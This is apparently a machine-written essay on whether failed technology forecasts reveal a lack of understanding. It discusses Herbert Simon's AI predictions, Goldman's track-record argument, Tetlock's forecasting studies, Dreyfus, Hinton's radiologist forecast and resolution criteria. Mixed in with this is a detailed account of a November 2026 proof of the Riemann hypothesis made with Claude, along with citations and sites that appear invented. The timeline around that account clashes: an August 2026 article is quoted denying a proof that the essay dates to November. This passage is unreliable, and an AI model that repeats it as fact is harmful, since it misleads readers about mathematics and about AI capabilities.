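# Do failed technology predictions show that a forecaster lacks understanding?

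## The argument from failed predictions

People deciding how far to trust an expert on a new technology often look at the expert's past predictions. They take a failed prediction as a reason to dismiss the expert and a correct one as a reason to listen. They are using predictions to test understanding, which here means knowing how something works well enough to explain it and to say what would happen if parts of it changed.

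One of the most quoted examples comes from artificial intelligence (AI). Herbert Simon (1965), in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do." Simon helped found the field and won both the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and the Nobel prize in economics. In 1985, no machine came close to doing all the work a person could do. AGIRecord, an anonymous website that collects failed AI forecasts, lists this forecast as closed, and a course page called *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* includes it among past misjudgments that should help students judge today's forecasts.

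### The premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The expert predicted that X would happen by date T.
2. X did not happen by T.
3. Someone who understood the subject would have been much less likely to predict this than someone who did not.
4. So the expert probably lacks understanding.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3. Without it, the argument shows only that the expert was wrong, not why. Statisticians would express "much less likely" as a likelihood ratio, the probability that a person with understanding makes the prediction divided by the probability that a person without it does. But every step raises its own question, and Simon's case poses difficulties at each one.

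The argument first requires that the expert actually made a checkable claim. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation, and found that some famous ones do not hold up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years." Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up." His denial is easy to believe, because the reporter also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald."

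Simon's sentence is genuine, but he had already printed it in 1960, which would put the deadline at 1980. It opens with the word "Technologically," and in the next sentence, which opens with "Economically," he says that people will keep their advantage in work on rough terrain, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had in mind a machine with general human-level intelligence. That reading may be too generous to Simon, because Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes another of his 1960 forecasts, that the technical capability to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" would exist in "much less than twenty-five years." Simon seems to have thought that machines would be able to do all of this work, although he didn't expect employers to use them for all of it.

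It can also be unclear whether a prediction was wrong or only late. In a 1957 talk Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the talk. Whether that counts as a failure or as a correct prediction with the wrong date depends on what the prediction was supposed to show. People can even disagree about whether a prediction failed. In 1994 Simon told an interviewer that all of his predictions had come true except the one about chess. Few others would have judged him so generously, but Langlois concedes that some of the claims are hard to judge. Simon had also expected computers to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade of 1960. Writing in 2002, Langlois thought that this might or might not have happened yet, depending on what counts as duplicating.

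Premise 3 depends on how hard the task was. If nearly everyone who understood computers in 1965 could see that twenty years was far too short, Simon's error looks like strong evidence that he lacked understanding. Some evidence suggests that a well-informed person could see it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future," if they ever came. Muehlhauser guesses that, had he been living then, he might well have joined the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of reading, but would probably have ended up nearer to Shannon after more than 40. He made that guess with fifty years of hindsight, however, and Stuart Armstrong points out in *AI prediction case study 1* that people readily convince themselves that past events could not have gone otherwise and that those present should have known it.

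Other evidence also counts against the premise. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, 32% expected them in twenty to fifty years, and 42% thought it would take longer. So seven years after Simon's book, about a quarter of the specialists were still making roughly his prediction. Cosma Shalizi goes further in his notes on *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, writing that Simon was wrong about the long-term effects of computers, "but everyone was."

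A panel discussion in 1961 is a bigger problem for premise 3. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, gave a sceptical lecture about what they could do. John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, told him that his general picture was "almost completely false." Minsky agreed with McCarthy, and Pierce did not change his mind. The people closest to the work were the optimists and the self-declared non-expert was the doubter, which is the reverse of what premise 3 needs. One panel proves little, and Shannon, who was also there, mostly sided with Pierce. Still, anyone who uses premise 3 against Simon has to explain why knowing more about the machines should have made a person less likely to say what he said. *1957: When Machines that Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), a blog post about the 1957 talk, calls Simon and his co-author Allen Newell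 "extremely well-informed" in a sentence expressing amazement at how much they expected to change in ten years.

Finally, a critic who says that a failed prediction shows a lack of understanding has to say what the forecaster did not understand. Understanding a field and forecasting it may be different abilities. Simon's writing from 1960 also contains a theory of how people and machines would divide up work. It rests on comparative advantage, the principle that a task should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better in absolute terms. Simon reasoned that if computers were a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, computers would take the investment decisions and executives would handle the grievances. He also thought that machines were much further from replacing human eyes, hands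 and legs than from replacing human calculation. Langlois judges that the predictions in that essay "hold up remarkably well." Simon was largely right about which jobs people would keep, even though he was badly wrong that same year about how soon machines would match people.

### Three kinds of forecast

Simon's sentence about "any work" gives an event and a deadline but no probability. Forecasts can also take other forms, and the form the expert used matters to the argument.

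A *point prediction* gives a single value or outcome. For example, Simon predicted in a May 1966 letter to *The New York Review of Books* that average income in 1986 would be $14,000 a year.

A *probability forecast* is an estimate of how likely an outcome is. Someone who thinks a coin favours tails might give the next toss a 70% chance of landing tails.

A *forecast of a date* is a prediction of when something will happen, sometimes with a margin of error. In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. He meant a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.

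Premise 2 fits point predictions best, because a stated value can turn out to be wrong. A single outcome does not show that a 30% forecast was wrong. A forecast of a date can miss by a month or by a century, and recording only that the event "did not happen by T" hides that difference.

### The same argument from successes

People use the same form of argument to defend experts as to attack them. The expert predicted X by T, X happened by T, and someone who did not understand the subject would have been much less likely to predict it, so the expert probably understands the subject. This argument also depends on its third step, which is premise 3 in reverse. It is easy to find successes for which that step is false. Someone could have correctly predicted in 1990 that computers would be faster in 2000 without knowing anything about how computers work.

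In *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), Scott Alexander takes the argument from success to a deliberately silly extreme. He proposes finding the economists who believed that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture when that view was unpopular, and investing in whatever company they recommend, because they have shown that they can pick out a true idea from many competing claims. Alexander says he is only partly joking. If general reasoning ability exists, being right about archaeology should count for something in economics. Most people will feel that it can't count for much, but an admirer who believes an engineer about one technology because the engineer was right about another is making a milder version of the same leap.

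### Why outsiders use records at all

Experts' old predictions are useful mainly to people who cannot judge the experts' reasoning directly, which is most people. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this problem its standard form in *Experts* (2001). He imagines a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no opinions in the field that the novice would trust to settle the matter. Goldman asks whether the novice, while remaining a novice, can have good reason to believe one over the other, and he lists five kinds of evidence that might help.

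The novice can listen to the experts' arguments (A). The novice won't be able to assess many of the premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. This is only weak evidence of greater expertise, because a practised debater can give the same impression. The novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side (B), but the count is misleading when the experts are not independent. If a guru's thousand followers believe whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that person would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. The novice can look at credentials and at what other specialists think of the two experts (C), but these are also forms of agreement among experts. Finally, the novice can look for interests and biases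 (D), which are often the easiest evidence to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to see.

That leaves the experts' past records (E), which Goldman thinks "may provide the novice's best source of evidence." He argues that a novice who cannot judge an expert's present claims may still be able to judge the old ones, because a claim can be beyond the novice's reach at one time and plain to everybody at another. His example is a solar eclipse forecast for Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether it would happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and check. If the same person keeps making such claims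 and keeps turning out right, the novice can infer that the person has some special knowledge or method, without knowing what it is. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. Goldman adds that luck is a poor explanation when there are very many possible answers, as there were for the engineers who had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon.

Critics of Simon cannot simply reverse Goldman's argument from success to expertise. Picking the correct answer from thousands is impressive because almost anybody would miss it. For the same reason, a miss on such a question is weaker evidence that the forecaster lacks expertise. An astronomer who gets an eclipse wrong has failed at something astronomers reliably do, whereas nobody had shown in 1965 that AI researchers could reliably predict when anything would arrive.

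Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally obtain an expert's track record. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses. In *Track Records*, Huang says that later philosophers have nonetheless tended to treat records as the gold standard for judging experts, and thinks this is too trusting. A top scientist may work only on very hard questions and so have a worse record than a lesser one. Huang also built a computer simulation in which scientists estimated the bias of a coin. Each scientist tossed the coin once per round and combined the results with the opinions of the colleagues who had the best records so far. Every record was public and correctly scored, but the group ended up less accurate than one whose members relied only on their own tosses. Early on, some scientists had good records by luck, and the rest copied them. Soon everyone believed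 much the same thing, so their records no longer showed who was better. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for fifty rounds of results before consulting one another. A simulation of coin tosses may not carry over to real careers, but experts on a new technology seldom have fifty scored predictions.

A novice in 1965 faced Goldman's problem when deciding whether to believe Simon and the other founders of AI or Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no standing in the field who had just written a paper comparing AI to alchemy. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compared Dreyfus's claims with those in the founders' proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field. They concluded that the founders should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure, yet Dreyfus did better. He was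 more accurate about the difficulties AI would meet in the following years, but his further claim that computers would never do what human brains can do has held up much worse. Armstrong, in *AI prediction case study 2*, adds that believing outsiders as a rule would also have been a mistake, since they are usually wrong.

Past records could not have helped the novice much, because the ten years that Simon had allowed for a computer to become chess champion did not run out until 1967. After that, people argued about the failed prediction. The mathematician Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drafted a reply to Dreyfus called *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Its third chapter is titled "Liars?", and the first section of that chapter is titled "Did Simon Hide the Unexpected Difficulties?"

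## Understanding a field and forecasting it

In 1960, Simon predicted both which jobs people would keep and how soon machines would match people. His mixed results are less puzzling if the two predictions required different abilities. Knowing how computers and offices work helps in predicting which jobs people will keep. Predicting when machines will match people also takes forecasting skill, the ability to give accurate probabilities or dates for future events by whatever method. People can know a field well without having much forecasting skill, and vice versa.

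*Forecasts are not enough*, an essay by a forecaster, gives the example of predicting when Chile will next have an earthquake above magnitude 8. A forecaster who knows no geology can count such earthquakes over the past century and work from the base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind happen. If there had been five (an invented number), the chance in any one year would be about 5%, and the chance of at least one in the next ten years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An expert who knew in detail how earthquakes happen, but not when the past ones had struck, would do much worse.

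The example is a little unfair to seismologists, who also know the dates of past earthquakes. Even so, no seismologist has ever reliably predicted the day or year of a major earthquake. The forecaster who counts past earthquakes may do about as well, and an insurance company might need nothing more. But that forecaster would be the wrong person to ask how to make a city safer.

A sceptic could reply that understanding is empty if it never improves a prediction. This is partly right. When people who understand something say what would happen if parts of it changed, they are making a conditional prediction. For example, seismologists can say that soft, wet ground will shake harder than solid rock in the same earthquake, and anyone with instruments can check. If they could make no claims of that kind, the sceptic would be right to call their understanding empty.

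Not every prediction is a fair test of understanding. Newton's mechanics predicts the planets very well because the solar system has few large bodies and little from outside disturbs them. It would do terribly at predicting what a camera pointed out of a window will record. Physicists can usually avoid this problem by isolating a simple system, such as a block on a slope, but economists can't isolate inflation from the central bank's next decision, an oil shortage or a spending bill. An economist might therefore understand one part of the economy very well and still forecast inflation less accurately than a statistical model fitted to past inflation.

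This defence can also protect bad theories. The essay's main example is the standard models of academic macroeconomics, which attribute most changes in inflation to "shocks" that economists add to complete the models. The models may describe something real that never appears in isolation, or they may be wrong, and poor forecasts alone can't show which. One reader suggested giving forecasters more complicated causal questions to see whether they still outperform the experts. The essayist doubted that this would show much, because a forecaster with a couple of hours for research could close most of the gap on any one well-defined question. That is probably true, but the forecaster would spend those hours reading what experts had written.

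### Which tasks let experts predict well

Research on expert judgement suggests that how well experts perform depends more on the task than on the person. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed the features of tasks that experts do well and of tasks they do badly. His good performers included weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, and his poor ones included clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce his list in their paper on AI predictions. The last column below applies the list to predicting when a technology that nobody has built will arrive.

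| Experts do well | Experts do badly | Dating a future technology |
|---|---|---|
| Static material | Changing material | Methods, hardware and funding all change |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour | Both, since people decide what to fund and buy |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree | They often disagree about what would count |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | Less predictable |
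| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | People expect errors |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | A first arrival happens once |
| Feedback | No feedback | Feedback may take decades |
| Objective analysis possible | Only subjective analysis | Mostly subjective |
| Problem splits into parts | Problem does not split | Splits partly |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | Rare, apart from trend lines |

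Armstrong and colleagues find that people who predict when AI will arrive have only one clear advantage, which is that everyone allows them some errors. They think an expert can make better predictions by splitting the problem into parts, or by designing a simple model and using its prediction. In several fields, such models have been more accurate than the experts who built them.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick judgements were often excellent. In 2009 they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the expert must have practised in it for a long time with prompt feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. A poker player, for example, can't know the next card, but the odds stay the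 same over thousands of hands.

Predicting when a new technology will arrive meets neither condition. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and makes hundreds of forecasts a year. Simon had to wait ten years to learn that his date for a computer chess champion was wrong, and by then the computers, the programs and the people funding them had all changed. At that pace, a forecaster gets feedback only a few times in a career.

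AI predictions look much as these lists suggest they would. Armstrong and colleagues analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' dates and 27 for non-experts'. If the experts had shared a reliable method, their dates should have been closer together, though the similar spread doesn't prove that they were no more accurate than the non-experts.

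### Effort and insight

Some dates are easier to predict than others, and Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between "grind" and insight to explain why. Grind is hard work and resources that people can confidently expect to be enough. Project managers often estimate it well, provided that they aren't working on the project themselves. The paper's best example is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which averages out the efforts of many engineers. Goals that depend on insight need an idea that nobody has had yet, and more work doesn't guarantee that anyone will have it.

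A 2014 paper used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as its example of a problem that needs insight. It is hard to see how anyone could predict when the hypothesis will be solved. If building AI is that sort of problem, then according to the paper, predicted dates for AI should have much wider margins of error.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Almost nobody had expected it. About a year earlier, the page for isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020)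 on the forecasting site Metaculus listed a forecast by 21 people that put the solution in December 2059. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago," which may well have been true at the time.

A 33-year miss is unsurprising if insights are hard to date, although a forecast centred on 2059 could still have left some chance for 2026. But the way the proof was found complicates the distinction between insight and effort. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began in a simpler setting, then steered the search towards another where he thought he could combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The result was 17 million lines of Lean code, which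 Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than humans have ever written. So the proof needed new ideas, and at least one came from a machine that took a company a great deal of money and engineering to build. If such effort can produce ideas, progress on some problems that used to require a brilliant human insight will depend more on how fast the models improve. The people best placed to predict when the proof would come may then have been those following AI closely, who were not always those who knew most about prime numbers.

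### Tetlock's experts

The best-known test of whether knowing a subject helps people forecast it is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic predictions, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. His own summary, *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, describes small forecasting tournaments that he ran from 1984 to 2003, in which 284 officials, professors, journalists and other experts made 28,000 predictions. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers, Rohrbaugh and colleagues, 2014) puts the number at about 29,000. Popular accounts often give 82,361, probably because that figure counts each probability separately, and the experts usually divided their probabilities among three outcomes, such as more of something, less of it or no change.

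Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with chance, which gives every outcome the same probability, and with simple rules, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue. He also had experts make forecasts outside their own fields and had undergraduates make forecasts after short briefings.

Collins's review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* sums up the results: "while experts are bad, others are worse." The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than the simple rules. Specialists also struggled to beat experts from other fields. The undergraduates did much worse than either group.

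In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject the popular reading of the study as proof that experts do no better than the chimpanzee. They also deny that it showed forecasting beyond five years to be futile, since it had no data on the question. The study does suggest that some knowledge of a subject helps a forecaster a good deal and that further specialisation adds little. A bad forecast may therefore help to tell an informed person from an uninformed one, but it's a poor way to tell a specialist from a well-read outsider. This weakens premise 3 of the argument from failed predictions most when the argument is used against a leading specialist, which is its most common use.

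How the experts thought mattered more than what they specialized in. Tetlock used two labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: "hedgehogs" explain most things with one big theory, while "foxes" take ideas from many places and doubt them more readily. The hedgehogs forecast worse than the foxes, especially on long-term questions in their own fields. This may be because extra knowledge gave them more ways to defend their theory, and many of the experts did make excuses when their forecasts proved wrong.

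Being a hedgehog may still help with other questions. The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in the online magazine Cato Unbound by citing Milton Friedman, who argued from simple theory in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. Friedman was predicting the effects of a policy, and understanding ought to help with that. Dan Gardner and Tetlock replied there in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that each of Cochrane's defences had already been discussed, either in the 2005 book or in a 2010 symposium about it. Even so, Friedman's case shows why a low score on a mixed set of political questions doesn't refute a theory.

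Another economist, Bryan Caplan, objects in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock screened out questions that experts would find "dumb," which in practice meant those on which a field had reached a solid consensus. Caplan concludes that the study shows experts are overconfident about controversial matters but doesn't test their core findings. He seems right, but this does little to defend people who predict when new technologies will arrive, because those dates are nearly always controversial. An engineer can rely on a core finding to rule out a perpetual motion machine, but has much less to go on when asked for the year in which fusion power will become cheap.

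The long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues is closer to technology. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as evidence, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022, when the last forecasts could be scored, specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the samples were small, that the forecasters had little time, and that people counted as experts if they had postgraduate training and saw the topic as central to their work. The specialists' lead grew when the forecasts were rescored as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and vanished when they were rescored as if there had been a nuclear war.

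A plausible reason for the lead is that a bomb programme takes years of work with centrifuges and uranium, which a specialist knows how to interpret, whereas a secession can depend on a single political crisis. The bomb was also an old invention by 1988, so the forecasters had to judge which governments would make the effort to build one, not when a scientist would have a new idea.

### Dartmouth against Dreyfus

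In 1955, the founders of AI proposed the Dartmouth conference, at which ten men would spend two months in the summer of 1956 trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these. Read literally, this is a more modest prediction than the proposal's reputation suggests, but Armstrong and colleagues judge that all of these tasks proved much harder than the proposal implied.

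The proposal was careful work. McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and the IBM computer designer Nathaniel Rochester divided the problem into sensible parts. They knew that searching through every possibility would be hopelessly slow, and they discussed how a machine might cope with randomness and unreliable components. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the four were confident because they had often got useful results from simple models of complicated problems, and they assumed the same approach would work for language and abstraction. Computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so there seemed no reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder. Researchers learned only later that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines.

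There were reasons for doubt even then. Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for thinking. The founders understood computers as well as anyone alive, but neither they nor anyone else understood how people use language.

Dreyfus taught phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people experience the world, so Armstrong and colleagues somewhat undersell him when they call him an intelligent outsider with no specific expertise in theories of mind. In his 1965 paper, he drew attention to the ambiguity of ordinary language, the importance of context and the unconscious processes by which people recognise objects. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with being right for the right reasons.

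He also reasoned like a forecaster. He noticed that AI projects had repeatedly started with an early success, moved on to grand claims and then run into unexpected difficulties, and he expected the optimism of 1965 to end the same way. This argument uses a base rate and needs no theory of mind, and the founders could have found the same pattern in their own field.

Dreyfus's claims about language have held up less well. He held that computers could not deal with ambiguity, but by 2014 Armstrong and colleagues could point to computers that produced understandable translations and beat people at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which is full of wordplay. In 2026 a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and takes instructions in ordinary language.

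Defenders of Dreyfus can answer that he meant the programs of his day, which followed explicit rules written by programmers. Most of his reasons do fit those programs best. A language model learns from examples, not written rules, how context resolves ambiguity, and a reader of Dreyfus might have guessed that something like this would be necessary. He later treated neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, as more promising than rule-based AI, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do.

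Dreyfus's conclusion in 1965 was broader than his reasons. He asked what could now be done and answered, "Nothing directly towards building machines which can be intelligent." For the long run he recommended thinking about "non-digital automata." He therefore left room for other kinds of machine but ruled out digital computers, whatever program they ran. Today's language models run on digital computers. Dreyfus later denied having called AI's achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues prefer to judge forecasters by what they wrote at the time. By that standard, his conclusion about digital computers was wrong.

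### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists raises the same problem with a forecaster from inside the field. Hinton did as much as anyone to develop neural networks. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would "do better than radiologists," then added that it might take ten years.

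Radiologists were in greater demand than ever in 2025. In May, Steve Lohr reported in *The New York Times* that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. In September, Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year. Hospitals were also adopting AI over this period. Mayo was using more than 250 AI models, with radiology among the heaviest users, and American regulators had cleared over 700 for radiology.

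Hinton was partly right about the narrow question of reading images, and within the five years he had predicted. In January 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their system had outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in a set of mammograms. But looking for one disease in one kind of scan is a small part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent much of the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and patients, and teaching.

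Some of the error did concern neural networks. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues tested networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. A machine learning expert could have foreseen this kind of problem in 2016, and it helps explain why good laboratory results took so long to change hospital practice.

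Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That fairly describes part of the forecast, but not his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice depended on what radiologists do all day and how hospitals would use the new tools, and Hinton had no special knowledge of either.

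## What makes a prediction checkable

In 2016 Hinton never specified what deep learning would do better than radiologists, so in 2025 he could say that he had meant only reading images. His critics have chosen their own criteria. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online list of predictions, marks his forecast as "Missed." To be graded correct, the forecast required demand for radiologists, or their number, to fall by about 2021. That is a fair test of Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but not of his claim about deep learning.

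Forecasters can prevent most disputes of this kind by setting resolution criteria, which define in advance what observation will make a prediction true or false.

### What to write down

Another forecast on the same site shows how to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who work on the risks of AI, disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. They looked for a question on which they expected different things and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Their question had everything that a checkable prediction needs:

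- an event that anyone can recognise: an AI scores enough for a gold medal
- a date: the 2025 contest at the latest
- a probability: at least 16% from Yudkowsky and 8% from Christiano
- a source that settles it: the contest's marks and its published cutoff for gold
- any conditions: the AI had to exist before the contest, so that nobody could build it around the questions

In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, which was the cutoff. Both men's predictions were clear enough to check against this result without asking what they had meant. But the site records the result as a "Hit" for Yudkowsky and leaves out the probability he gave. His forecast was closer than Christiano's, but he never said that an AI would reach the cutoff.

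### The clairvoyance test

The decision analyst Ronald Howard devised a quick test for ambiguity in a question. The question passes if a clairvoyant who can see every fact about the future, but can't read the forecaster's mind, could answer it without asking what any of it means.

Many famous predictions are too vague to check. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, said that there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting "any significant market share." People still quote this as one of the worst technology predictions. To check it, we would need to know which market he meant, how large a share is significant, and by when. Ballmer partly clarified this in the same interview, where he talked about all the phones sold in the world and guessed that Apple might get 2% or 3%. *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by Tetlock and Gardner, reports that in late 2013 the iPhone had about 6% of the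 world market for mobile phones, but 42% of American smartphones. Ballmer's guess was too low for the world market, and would have been much further off if he had meant American smartphones.

A prediction can have a clear event and date and still be uncheckable because it expresses the probability in vague words. In 1951, the office of Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility." When a State Department official asked what odds he had in mind, Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

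In 1964 Kent proposed giving probability words fixed numerical meanings, such as 75% for "probable," give or take 12 points. Some colleagues objected that a number looks more exact than the evidence behind it. But a forecaster can always give a range, and using a vague word instead doesn't reduce the uncertainty; it only keeps the reader from seeing how large it is.

Later studies have found the same spread. In 2018, Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked roughly 1,700 people to put numbers on such phrases, and most answers for "real possibility" fell between 20% and 80%. Defining the phrases only partly helps. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) showed people sentences from reports on climate change, and the readers put the probabilities closer to 50% than intended, even when they had the official definitions in front of them.

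"Could" and "may" are worse, because they don't rule anything out. Someone who says fusion power could be cheap by 2040 will be right whatever happens.

### Extracting a claim from a text

Experts often write about a technology without intending to make a forecast, so anyone who wants to test them must first work out what their claims imply. Armstrong and colleagues start by asking what someone who believes the text should expect to see that someone who rejects it should not. Then they define the terms. If an author predicts an "Omega point" in 2040, the grader has to read closely enough to know what would count as one and, more importantly, what wouldn't. If the conclusion has no visible consequences, the grader looks for some in the intuitions behind it.

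The hardest case is the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines himself locked in a room, using written instructions to answer messages in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. He concludes that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program. Since he allows that the machine might behave exactly like a person, nothing it does could prove him wrong.

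Armstrong and colleagues therefore draw a prediction from the arguments around Searle's thought experiment. Searle believed that AI researchers were fooling themselves when they gave a program symbols with labels like "red" and "block" and credited it with grasping those concepts. The prediction is that AI built purely on such symbols would not succeed, and Armstrong and colleagues count it as correct because the field later moved away from that approach.

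Another prediction takes more steps to derive. Suppose two teams race to build a machine that can pass for a person in conversation. One team programs an ordinary computer, and the other builds its machine out of brain-like components. On Searle's view, only the second machine might really understand. If it is also hard to simulate understanding without having it, the second team should be more likely to win.

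In 2014 it was too early to judge that prediction. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with both a human and a language model, GPT-4.5, and then say which was the human. They picked the model as the human 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 runs on ordinary digital hardware, so the first team seems to have won. Searle had expressly denied that a program simulating neurons would understand anything, which answers the objection that a neural network is brain-like. The result counts against the assumption that understanding is hard to simulate without having it. Armstrong and colleagues had added that assumption themselves, so the result doesn't refute Searle.

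Armstrong and colleagues recognise the danger of distorting a claim when restating it. They cite Schopenhauer's satirical guide to winning arguments, which recommends stretching an opponent's claim and shrinking one's own. For example, Bruce Edmonds argued that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. A careless reader could stretch this into a proof that AI is impossible, but Edmonds's argument allows for a machine that beats every human at everything humans ever do. The philosopher John Lucas did argue that AI is impossible, because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain logical sentence about itself. Armstrong and colleagues reduce this to "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs." If this prediction comes true, Lucas should get credit only for the weaker claim.

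They don't always follow their own advice. They also extract from Searle the prediction that philosophical progress on meaning "may help" people design better AI and mark it correct, though it is hard to imagine what would have made it incorrect.

### When the condition never holds

Armstrong and colleagues also treat a scenario as a conditional prediction. One of their examples is that mass unemployment will follow if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. If nobody builds one, the prediction goes untested. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false, but nobody would give a forecaster credit for that. Forecasting tournaments usually cancel questions whose condition is never met and score no one. If the forecaster also said how likely the condition was, a grader can still score that estimate.

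Conditional predictions show a forecaster's understanding best, but they are hard to check when the condition isn't met. Sometimes the condition has been met in another country or industry, and the grader can check the prediction there.

If a prediction depends on a condition, the forecaster must state it at the start. In 1949 the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the reader's front door and added, "It's yours when you pay for it." Graders have taken this as a promise of cheap commercial flights and marked it wrong. A defender can say that Heinlein predicted only that the technology would be ready once someone funded it, and nobody has yet paid to send people to another planet. The surrounding text discusses retirement homes on the moon, which supports the graders' reading.

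In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now." His defenders can't say that better farming prevented the famines, because he had already said that no such effort would.

### Four gradings of Ray Kurzweil

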